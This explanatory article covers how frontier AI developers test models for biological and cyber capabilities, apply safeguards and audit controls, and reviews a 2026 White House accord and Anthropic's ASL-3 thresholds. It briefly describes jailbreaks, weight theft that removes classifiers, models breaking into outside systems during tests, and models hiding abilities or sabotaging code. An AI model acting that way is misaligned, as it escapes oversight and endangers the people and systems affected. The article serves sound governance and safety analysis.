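# Biosecurity and cybersecurity in frontier AI developers' internal audits

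## Capability tests, safeguards and internal audits

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Their models answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same skills that make a model useful to a vaccine researcher or a network engineer could also make it useful to someone planning an attack. Developers therefore test their major models for a short list of dangerous abilities. Those related to biological and chemical weapons and to breaking into computer systems are near the top of the list. If a test result worries developers, they add safeguards.

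The question of who checks that the safeguards stay in place is newer. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). These three terms come from the governance of banks and listed companies, and AI researchers use some of them differently.

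### One risk, from test to audit

Suppose a developer has just finished training a model, and one risk is that it could help someone with no laboratory training make a dangerous virus.

The company starts with a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do. Specialists might ask it hard virology questions or have it find the planted mistakes in a laboratory protocol. The score depends a good deal on elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out the model's full ability through tools, prompting, extra training or a larger computing budget. A model that fails when asked once, plainly, may succeed when it can search the literature and try ten times. A low score after little elicitation is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, since a determined user may work harder than the testers did.

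The company then compares the result with a threshold, a level of dangerous capability that it defined in advance and that triggers stronger safeguards. By the time the results arrive, the company has a launch date, and probably a rival that has one too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. Writing the threshold down before the test makes it harder to decide afterwards that any result is acceptable. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that recent models have crossed developers' thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that the developers' own rules then called for stronger protections.

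Suppose the imaginary model crosses its threshold too. The company uses safeguards, which are measures that stop a capable model from being used for harm. It trains the model to refuse certain requests and adds a classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It also checks who its customers are and reserves the less restricted version for laboratories it has vetted.

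Six months later an engineering team launches a new product on the same model and forgets to connect the classifier. Or a large customer, whose legitimate vaccine work the classifier keeps blocking, asks for an exemption and gets one with no end date. The classifier is exactly as accurate as it was on the day of the test, but some of the traffic no longer passes through it. Companies guard against this with internal controls: procedures or mechanisms that keep a given risk within limits. Here they might include a release checklist that nobody can skip, an alarm that sounds when requests reach the model unscreened, and a rule that two named people approve every exemption. (Auditors use the word broadly and would call the classifier itself a control as well.)

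Finally, an auditor who does not operate the controls checks whether they work. She compares the list of all products with the classifier's logs, checks a sample of exemptions for the two approvals, and asks what the staff on duty did on the nights when the alarm went off. An internal auditor reports her findings to the board of directors.

A bank does much the same with its traders. Suppose a trading desk may put no more than $50 million at risk. Analysts estimate how much its positions could lose in a bad week, and software blocks any trade that would take the desk over the limit. The auditor checks whether anyone traded past the limit last year, who could raise it, and whether anyone did so without telling the risk department. She doesn't forecast the market. In MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, Bill Wright, head of government affairs at the storage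 company Everpure, drew this parallel for the accord, saying its structure resembles the way organisations already manage financial and cybersecurity risk. He added the condition that auditors need the underlying records, including how a model changed over time and what it did after release.

### Uplift, and why the safeguards go off and on

A capability test is more relevant to real danger when it measures how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as textbooks and the internet. Researchers call this difference uplift.

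In a hypothetical trial, 100 volunteers with no laboratory training attempt a harmless procedure that resembles one step in making a virus. Fifty have only the internet, and fifty have the internet and the model. Five of the internet-only volunteers succeed (10%), compared with ten of those with the model (20%). The uplift can be reported as 10 percentage points or as a doubling of the success rate, and the choice can depend on who writes the report. If nine internet-only volunteers had succeeded, the uplift would have been only 2 percentage points, even though the success rate with the model would still be 20%. A success rate therefore cannot establish uplift without a comparison group.

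The trial is also too small to show whether the model helped. With fifty people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that 10-point difference runs from roughly minus 4 to plus 24 points, which is consistent with the model giving no help or a great deal of it.

It is also hard to infer the effect on a whole project from the effect on one step. Suppose a project has four steps and an unaided person has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The chance of finishing is about 6%. If the model raises the chance at each step to 60%, the chance of finishing rises to about 13%, so a gain that looks modest in any single test roughly doubles the chance of the outcome people fear. But this calculation assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently and that the model helps with every one. If one step requires a material the person cannot get, for example, the chance of finishing stays near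 zero however good the advice on the other three.

Evaluators usually run capability tests with the safeguards reduced or off. A model that declines to explain a procedure may not know it, or may know it and have learned to decline, and the test score is the same either way. The difference matters because safeguards can fail. Users find wordings that get past refusals (jailbreaks), and someone who steals a copy of the model can remove its protections. Testers who switch off the classifier and use a version without trained refusals learn what the model could do for such people.

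Unlike capability tests, safeguard tests have to measure how often a hostile user gets through, so testers attack the model as customers use it, with every layer of protection switched on. If a classifier and the model's refusals together stop 98% of attempts at a dangerous request, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87). Real attempts are not independent, and a company that bans accounts after a few suspicious requests reduces the number of attempts, which is a good reason to test the layers together. Still, this calculation supports the concern of Gomez and colleagues, who point out that refusals and classifiers let through a measurable share of dangerous requests and that the remaining risk may be material at scale.

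### Evaluating a model and auditing a control

An evaluation establishes a fact about a model, for instance that it solved 14 of 20 virology problems, whereas an audit judges an organisation against a rule. An audit might find that two products ran without screening for eleven weeks, although the policy requires it on every product. In public debate, both tend to be called "auditing".

A company may run excellent evaluations and then launch the model despite the results, a failure that more evaluation would not expose. It may also follow its handbook exactly while using tests too weak to detect the capability in question, in which case an auditor who only checks for signatures will pass it. An AI safety auditor therefore cannot leave the science entirely to the scientists. Gomez and colleagues include the validity of capability evaluations among the things that internal auditors could examine.

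Specialists have not settled on a vocabulary for audits and evaluations. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. They define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. An audit therefore often includes evaluations. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) compares a financial audit, in which an accounting firm checks a company's statements against an accounting standard, with a "model audit", in which an organisation such as METR tests a model on a list of tasks. Schuett acknowledges that METR, which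 measures what AI models can do on their own, does not regard itself as an auditor. Its work is closer to that of an external assessor, an outside body that tests a developer's models, safeguards or procedures.

In ordinary speech, "internal audit" means any check that a company does in-house. In corporate governance, Schuett explains, it means a particular function, usually a team, that evaluates whether the company's risk management and controls work, is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. A developer could therefore truthfully announce an internal audit when one engineer had looked over another's tests, even if the board didn't know about it. Schuett uses the corporate sense, as do Gomez and colleagues, who trace the discipline back to the 1930s. They report that most outside checking of frontier developers is still narrow, consisting of tests of particular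 capabilities and safeguards, plus security certificates. They found little evidence of anyone giving assurance about a developer's governance and controls across the whole company.

### The three lines

Large companies commonly divide risk management among three groups, called lines. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, maintains the best-known version, the Three Lines Model. It reissued the model in July 2026, mainly for boards, according to its *Statements of Position*. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI company could adopt the model.

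| Line | Job | At a bank | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Runs the work and manages the risks in it | Traders and their managers | Research and product teams |
| Second | Advises, monitors and challenges the people who run the work | Risk and compliance departments | Risk, legal and compliance staff |
| Third | Checks both independently and reports to the board | Internal audit | Internal audit |

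On this scheme, a developer's evaluation team mostly belongs in the first line, because Schuett counts estimating risks as part of running the work. He also puts measures that reduce risk there, such as further training on selected data and limits on access. That places the safety researchers who build refusals and classifiers in the first line too. They have an interest in hearing that their classifiers work, even though the name "safety team" suggests oversight. Safety staff who review other teams' launches and can object to them do second-line work.

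Schuett nonetheless thinks companies should arguably avoid giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics and policy teams, which he says rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. He would prefer to expand the remit of the risk departments that big technology companies already have, though he found in 2022 that these dealt mostly with business risks such as lawsuits and reputational damage. One drawback is that second-line staff might not understand viruses and software exploits well enough to challenge the first-line experts who do. Critics of the model in banking have similarly complained that second-line staff often lack the skill to question the first line's work, or see only what the first line chooses to show them.

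The Chartered IIA's *Explained*, a British guide to the 2020 edition of the Three Lines Model, accepts that some sectors blend the first two lines. It also mentions evaluation as a possible third-line role, provided that internal audit can confirm the evaluators are independent of management. An evaluation team that answers to the head of research would fail that condition. Internal auditors can also commission attacks on an AI model to check whether the other lines missed something. The same test can therefore belong to any of the three lines, depending on who ordered it and who receives the result.

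Internal auditors do not decide whether a model is released. Under the IIA's 2026 statement of position, internal audit takes on no management responsibility and has no decision-making authority, according to the summary by Mims (2026) in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. Its influence comes from the board, which can replace a chief executive and otherwise depends on executives for information. Auditors can still consult the staff whose work they review. It would be hard to audit a biological evaluation without talking to the biologists, and the IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) observes that independence from management does not mean isolation.

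The case for bringing this model to AI companies rests largely on plausibility. The model is widely used elsewhere. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% of respondents said their organisation followed it, and a 2021 survey of chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 96% of financial institutions did. But he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and it did not prevent past scandals and crises, though poor implementation might explain that. The evidence for internal audit on its own is somewhat better. In one survey of 37 German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but this is evidence about perceived risk rather than measured harm.

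### Two meanings of cybersecurity

In discussions of AI developers, "cybersecurity" can refer to cyber capability, which is a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in other people's computer systems. It can also refer to the security of the developer's own systems, including its customers' data and its model weights, the files that contain the trained model. Brundage and colleagues place cyberattacks under intentional misuse and the theft of a model under information security, which they treat as separate categories of risk.

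Evidence about a model's cyber capability differs from evidence about the developer's own security. Evaluators study cyber capability by giving a model targets to attack, often in a cyber range, a simulated network where attacks don't affect real systems. To judge the developer's security, an auditor asks who can copy the weights, whether the company logs each access, and what happened when hired testers tried to break in. Security certificates such as ISO and SOC 2, which developers already obtain, cover how the company handles its systems and data, so a company can hold both and still sell a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities in other networks.

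The two problems overlap when somebody steals a model. Gomez and colleagues point out that refusals and classifiers do nothing to stop the theft of weights. They also do little afterwards, because the classifier is a separate program on the developer's servers, so the thief can run the stolen copy without it, and he can train the refusals away. He then has roughly the model that the evaluators tested with the safeguards off, so a high score in a biological or cyber evaluation is also a reason for the developer to secure the weights.

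## The White House Accord and the reasons for starting with biology and cyber

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of commitments on how developers should check their own models. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI, and Trump that day ordered federal agencies to adopt the term.) Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined similar commitments in 2023, did not sign.

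Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

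### The four layers

The companies commit themselves to four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes almost in full:

1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, and that keep models from hacking into systems. (Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends.)
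2. An internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work, and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same things from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

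The wording does not require the internal team to be independent of management, as internal audit in the corporate sense would be.

A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty, and no federal agency supervises compliance. The National Law Review adds that the text sets no qualifications or independence standard for auditors, so a company may choose and pay its own. The company need not publish the auditor's findings. If the findings are serious, the board committee should see that the company fixes the problem, but the company need not delay a launch in the meantime.

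For auditors, the accord's main omission is a common standard to audit against. It sets no capability thresholds and requires no safeguards, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it has no single testing method. An auditor can therefore only hold each company to its own policies, so two companies could both receive clean reports even if one screens every biological request and the other screens only a few. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which could fill the gap. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination on the pace of development.

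In December the administration and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies committed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls, which the auditor would audit against, by 31 January 2027.

### What the internal controls have to cover

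Under the accord, companies monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The word "like" marks these areas as examples, and the sentence doesn't rank them against each other or above the risks it omits. A company would comply if it monitored only these three areas, or if it also monitored others, such as political manipulation. Because the accord has almost no other technical content, companies could easily treat the three examples as the complete list.

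The commitment in these areas is also only to monitor. A company could satisfy this half of the sentence by recording that its model had become able to help design a dangerous virus, without restricting anyone's access to the model.

The other half has a stronger verb, saying companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". If a criminal asks a model to break into a hospital's network and it complies, the danger comes from what the model can do. But a model given a harmless task by an engineer might also break into the network because a file there would help it finish. Nobody made a dangerous request in that case, so a classifier would find nothing to block. The useful controls are limits on what the model can reach and an alarm on what it does. The accord therefore covers both the help models give attackers and the hacking they do without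 being asked, and an audit of the first would not cover the second. Infosecurity Magazine connects the clause on hacking with a series of disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta about models that reached outside systems during tests.

The White House's December statement is narrower than the accord. Companies were to announce a roadmap by the end of the year for controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity", as quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The statement omits capabilities and chemical threats, and the stated purpose is to stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. That purpose fits biosecurity badly, because a model can coach someone through growing a virus without accessing any system. The accord's text still stands, but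 a company that based its roadmap on the December statement could leave out the misuse of biology almost entirely.

### Earlier lists of priority risks

The voluntary commitments that seven companies gave President Biden in July 2023 already paired biology and cyber. Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) summarizes the companies' promise as security testing against major risks "such as to biosecurity and cybersecurity". The full commitments also covered a model's use of tools, its capacity to copy itself, and bias. Some called for outside oversight but did not specify who would do the auditing, much like the accord three years later. Sixteen companies had joined by July 2024, most recently Apple, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*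 (2024).

Biden's executive order of October 2023 was broader, and the official White House text also covers job quality and the surveillance of workers. For the most capable models, it singled out three abilities: lowering the barrier to weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A national security memorandum of October 2024 then directed the Commerce Department to lead voluntary testing of models before release, which might cover chemical, biological and cyber misuse, according to Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*.

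Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but the federal government continued to pair biology with cyber. The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and the assessment of models for national security risks. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets companies submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. It also directs agencies to develop benchmarks for cyber capability, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

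The European Union and California drew up their own lists in 2025. Developers of general-purpose models can choose to follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 is a transparency law for frontier developers.

| Document | Status | Risks it names |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Voluntary | Biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; use of tools and physical systems; self-replication; bias and discrimination |
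| Executive order, October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; evasion of human control |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Federal policy | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Voluntary route to compliance with a law | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
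| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Law | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; evasion of control |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary for companies | Cyber capabilities |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Cybersecurity; biosecurity; chemical threats; unintended hacking by models |

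Every row includes cyber, and every row except the June 2026 order's includes biology. Michigan Public reported that the order's testing provisions concern cyber capability. The documents differ more on what a model might do on its own. The 2023 order, the EU Code and SB 53 all name loss of control or something close to it. The Action Plan and the June order do not single it out for testing, and the accord covers it only in the form of hacking.

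Definitions also differ within cybersecurity. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal who directs a model step by step would arguably fall outside that clause. The 2023 order addressed what such a criminal could do. A company could therefore have good controls under one definition and none under the other.

Seven lists agree on biology and cyber, but this is much weaker evidence for the choice than seven independent judgments would be, because the people who draft such lists read the earlier ones and consult many of the same companies and researchers. Two American administrations, the EU and California have different politics, so the pairing is unlikely to be one government's whim, but the reasons for it still need to be examined.

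### The argument, tested in each field

The usual case for giving biology and cyber priority has five steps. The harm could be very large. Some people already want to cause it. Most of them lack the expertise, which a model could supply. Developers can test whether a model supplies it. And governments already treat some knowledge in these fields as dangerous, so a developer that withholds it is following an existing principle.

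Biology has the stronger claim to priority because of the scale of harm it could cause. The 1918 influenza and COVID-19 each killed millions of people, and an infectious agent keeps spreading after the person who released it has stopped acting. Deliberate biological attacks have so far been far smaller. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people in the United States. The fear is of an attack closer in scale to a pandemic, which nobody has yet carried out. Chemical weapons do not reproduce, so the maximum harm from a single attack is lower.

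Most cyberattacks cause financial losses and delays, and victims can usually restore their systems. But in 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Russian military intelligence aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies around the world and did damage that US officials put at about $10 billion. An attack on hospitals or a power grid could also kill people. Still, engineers can patch software in days, and nobody can make people immune to a new pathogen that quickly.

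The ranking reverses when it comes to existing attackers. Criminal gangs and intelligence services break into computer systems every day, and their motives are well known. Regulators are already responding. PYMNTS reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until the end of October 2026 to show how they would defend against AI-driven attacks. Far fewer people have tried to cause mass death with biology. Most criminals want money, most terrorists have found explosives and guns easier, and a state that releases a contagious virus may infect its own population. The argument for biology therefore depends on a very small number of people, but they would be enough to cause mass death.

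Two cases offer evidence about what has stopped those few, but they don't settle the question. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s. It tried to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax and apparently harmed nobody with either, then in 1995 killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground with sarin, a chemical weapon. By contrast, the FBI concluded that the sender of the American anthrax letters was a researcher who worked on anthrax at an army laboratory. Specific expertise may be the barrier, but both cases fit equally well with the barrier being practical laboratory skill or access to the right strain. The difference matters because a model can describe a technique much more easily than it can give someone the practical skill to carry it out.

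Expertise is a less consistent barrier in cyber than in biology. Many intruders get by with stolen passwords and rented tools, and a model mainly helps them work faster, reach more targets and write better deceptive emails. Finding a weakness that nobody has found before does require rare skill, and a model that could do it would give ordinary criminals a capability that only well-funded groups have now. A model can also carry out a cyberattack itself, which makes its own success rate informative, whereas in biology it has to work through a person (or at least through someone's laboratory), so the natural measure is uplift.

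Cyber ability is much easier to test than biological ability. Evaluators can see whether a model breaks into a cyber range, and they can repeat the attempt a hundred times overnight. No ethical test in biology can go that far, because no one may ask volunteers to make a pandemic virus. Testers instead use hard questions, written plans and harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones, and then have to judge how much the results show about a model's ability to help with dangerous work. The claim that developers can test for dangerous abilities is therefore strong for cyber, but it holds for only parts of the problem in biology.

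Established rules give a developer the most support in biology and chemistry. International conventions ban biological and chemical weapons, and many countries require a license to work with the most dangerous pathogens. Scientists disagree about which details should be withheld, but a developer can appeal to a widely shared view that some should be when its model declines to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious.

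Cybersecurity has nearly the opposite custom. The law mostly forbids breaking in, while security researchers publish weaknesses once the software's maker has had time to fix them, and defenders learn by attacking systems. Trump's June order follows this custom by setting up a clearinghouse to review and share information about vulnerabilities. It would not be sensible for a government to do the same with instructions for making biological viruses. A classifier that blocks every question about how an exploit works would hurt the people who repair systems, perhaps more than it would hurt attackers, who can use other tools. Checking who is asking and what they are doing therefore suits cybersecurity more often than banning the subject.

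### Expected harm: an example with invented numbers

Biology is thus a starting point mainly because its worst case is so large, and cyber mainly because its attackers are numerous and persistent. The two can be compared by expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. All the numbers below are invented to show how the arithmetic works and are not estimates.

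| | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one event | $20 million | $10 trillion |
| Frequency without the model | 200 a year | 0.10% chance a year |
| Frequency with the model | 300 a year | 0.12% chance a year |
| Expected annual cost without the model | $4 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected annual cost with the model | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| Increase | $2 billion | $2 billion |

The model causes 100 additional cyberattacks a year, a 50% increase. It also raises the annual probability of a biological catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points. The expected cost rises by the same amount in both cases.

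The increase in cyberattacks would be much easier to detect than the increase in biological risk. If cyberattacks occur independently at an average of 200 a year, the yearly count typically varies by about 14 in either direction (the square root of 200) by chance, so a jump to 300 would be obvious within a year, provided victims notice and report the attacks. However, PYMNTS notes that some of the organisations that OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into during tests never noticed. The extra biological risk amounts to one additional event every 5,000 years, so no record of past events could confirm or refute it.

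In cyber, an auditor can compare what a company's controls caught with what happened to victims outside the company. In biology, the probability of a year without an attack is 99.90% without the model and 99.88% with it, so such a year is almost equally likely whether the company's classifier is excellent or has been off for months. The auditor has to test the control directly, because its failure would probably have no visible effect until the model helped someone carry out an attack.

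The example supports putting biology on the list but is less helpful for deciding how much of the budget to give it, because nobody can currently say with confidence how much a real model would raise the annual chance of catastrophe. If the increase were 0.002 percentage points instead of 0.02, the extra expected cost would be $200 million. At 0.2 points, it would be $20 billion.

The columns also oversimplify both fields. They leave out cyber's worst case. If a model also raised the annual chance of a $5 trillion attack on power and payments by 0.01 percentage points, the cyber column would grow by another $500 million. Averages also treat a loss that a society absorbs every year as equal to one that might take decades to recover from, so anyone who cares about recovery should give the biological column more weight than the totals suggest.

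### Objections to the choice

The arithmetic applies to any catastrophe, including humans losing control of an AI system, because even a tiny probability of enormous harm matters. Critics can fairly ask why this argument is used to include biology but not loss of control. At least one signatory, Anthropic, evidently takes the wider danger seriously. Basu reports that the company warned investors, in a leaked prospectus for its stock market listing, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

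On this point the accord is weaker than the 2023 order, the EU Code and SB 53, and the objection largely succeeds. A defender of the accord can point to the word "like", the mention of alignment and the clause on hacking. A model that breaks into systems without instructions has escaped its developer's control in a small way, and monitoring for such break-ins should catch some of the behaviour that would matter in a larger failure. But a model could also hide its abilities during a test or sabotage the code it writes for its developer, using only systems it has permission to use.

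It works less well for persuasion and automated AI research, although both could matter a great deal. A persuasion campaign spreads its harm over millions of conversations, most of which look like ordinary argument, and much of it is legal. An auditor can check whether a company blocks instructions for making sarin. To check whether it blocks excessive persuasion, she would first need someone to define "excessive", and few people would want the company or the White House to do so. This difficulty is a reason to start with other risks, although it is not hopeless, since the EU Code does include harmful manipulation.

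Developers are trying hard to build automated AI research, meaning models that do the work of improving models, and no classifier will block it. The danger is that a company might move so quickly that it passes from one threshold to the next before its auditors have finished with the first. Preventing this requires a limit on pace or more frequent checks, and the accord includes neither. None of the lists in the table has a separate entry for automated AI research.

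The availability of tests partly explains why developers chose cyber, but it does not explain why they chose biology, despite another complaint that it explains both. The outcome people fear in biology cannot be tested, and even the partial tests are slow and expensive. If ease of measurement had decided the choice, the lists would probably have put bias ahead of biology, because researchers can measure bias cheaply.

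The complaint is more convincing when applied within each field. A company can run a biology quiz in an afternoon, while a trial of whether novices do better at the bench takes months, so quizzes are likely to make up most of the evidence. An auditor who accepts a quiz because it produced a number would be repeating the mistake. A practical reply is that a team has to learn auditing on something. Once a company has a complete list of its products, reliable logs and a board committee that reads reports, it can use them for harder risks. That reply depends on someone extending the audits to those risks, and none of the December dates is for doing so.

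The last objection is political. It holds that biology and cyber come first because defence and intelligence officials worry about them, and that the public's other concerns get much less weight. The administration's own documents lend this view support. The White House's fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), refers to protecting critical systems from attacks by adversaries. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that the policy was about cybersecurity and national security rather than broader AI safety. Klare (2026) notes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that a presidential memorandum on national security followed four days after the order. In Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a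 free-market think tank, called the order a "significant win for the military-industrial complex".

An official's interest in a danger does not make the danger less real, and the EU and California, which do not run American defence policy, named the same fields. The objection is stronger against how governments examine these fields than against their choice of fields. An intelligence agency will want to know whether a model helps a foreign power attack the electricity grid, while a clinic with one part-time technician has more reason to ask whether it helps a teenager with ransomware. Those questions need different tests.

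Secrecy is the other drawback. The June order provides for classified benchmarks, and the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework for reviewing models, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, has no role in the order. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a detailed biological test can serve as a guide to the dangerous steps. But the accord does not require companies to publish their audits either, so a developer could pass a classified test and an unpublished audit, and outsiders would learn only that it had passed.

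Developers also benefit from starting with biology and cyber. A person quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* said that the leading companies have good reasons to raise alarms but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities". Most customers will take a model that is dangerously good at finding weaknesses in software to be very good at software in general. This is a reason to have someone other than the developer check whether such claims overstate or understate what the model can do.

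## Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons thresholds

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, under stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic required these protections for any model that reached its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, meaning that the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use one. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2025), the test report that accompanied the launch, that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

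The stricter protections were AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of measures against misuse of a model and theft of its weights. All earlier Anthropic models had run under a weaker package, ASL-2.

### The "cannot rule out" rule

Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 for any model that had reached the threshold. Anthropic explained when it announced the decision that the policy also required ASL-3 for any model it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

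Anthropic's rule matters most when a test is inconclusive, because it then requires safeguards. Anyone who wants to do without them has to show that they are unnecessary, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a better test. If a company had to add safeguards only after showing that a model is dangerous, an inconclusive test would let it launch without them, and it would benefit from a weak test.

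But "sufficiently far" has no numerical definition, so somebody has to decide whether it applies. At Anthropic, one internal team tested the model and a second team criticised the first team's report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, then made the decision.

The rule is also easier to follow when the safeguards already exist. Anthropic was already building ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024. After it launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had improved on some weapons-related tests, it decided to apply the safeguards to its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It could therefore take the cautious option and still launch Opus 4.

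### The evidence on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's most direct measure of uplift was a plan-writing trial. Participants had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Each group had 8 to 10 people. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

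The control group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%. A group using Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model launched at the same time, scored 42%. Anthropic divided each model's score by the control score, which gave an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Its threat analysis had classed uplift of up to 2.8 times as acceptable risk and 5 times or more as significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic judged the result close enough to it that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

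That was a reasonable way to treat such a small trial. Both averages had a margin of ±13 percentage points. If the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been about 2.9 times, which is above the threshold.

The 5-times threshold made less sense because no model could have reached it. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much. Both thresholds came from an analysis of real-world risk, where an unaided person's chance of success may be tiny and could easily multiply by five, whereas the plans' scores were capped at 100%.

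A mark of 63% also does not mean a 63% chance of success. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so presumably none would have worked as written, and a count of workable plans would have shown no uplift.

Anthropic also used several tests without a control group.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-writing trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
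| Two long virology tasks | Under 50% rules out the need for ASL-3; over 80% establishes it | 83% and 72% |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line, as was Sonnet 3.7 |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory skills | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Expert red-teaming | No fixed line | Substantially higher risk in some parts of the process; critical errors remained |

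These results are inconclusive. Opus 4 scored above the threshold for requiring ASL-3 on one of the long virology tasks and well below it on the 33 questions, and the questions with images no longer distinguished between models. The 33 questions were also weak evidence because Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

For the red-teaming, Deloitte's biosecurity staff held three days of conversations to look for ways the model could help an attacker. Several of Anthropic's outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Such impressions are hard to weigh against a score, but an expert may notice useful advice that a quiz doesn't cover.

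Deloitte graded the plans, ran this red-teaming, wrote the 33 questions and helped develop the virology tasks. If its specialists were wrong about which steps are hardest, the mistake could affect all four results.

Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own in 2025. It relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, and focused its own work on biology.

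### What ASL-3 required

The first half of ASL-3 concerns deployment, meaning the model as customers use it. Anthropic's main safeguard was a set of classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers. To train them, staff labeled uses as prohibited, sensitive but possibly legitimate, or clearly harmless, then had a model generate examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

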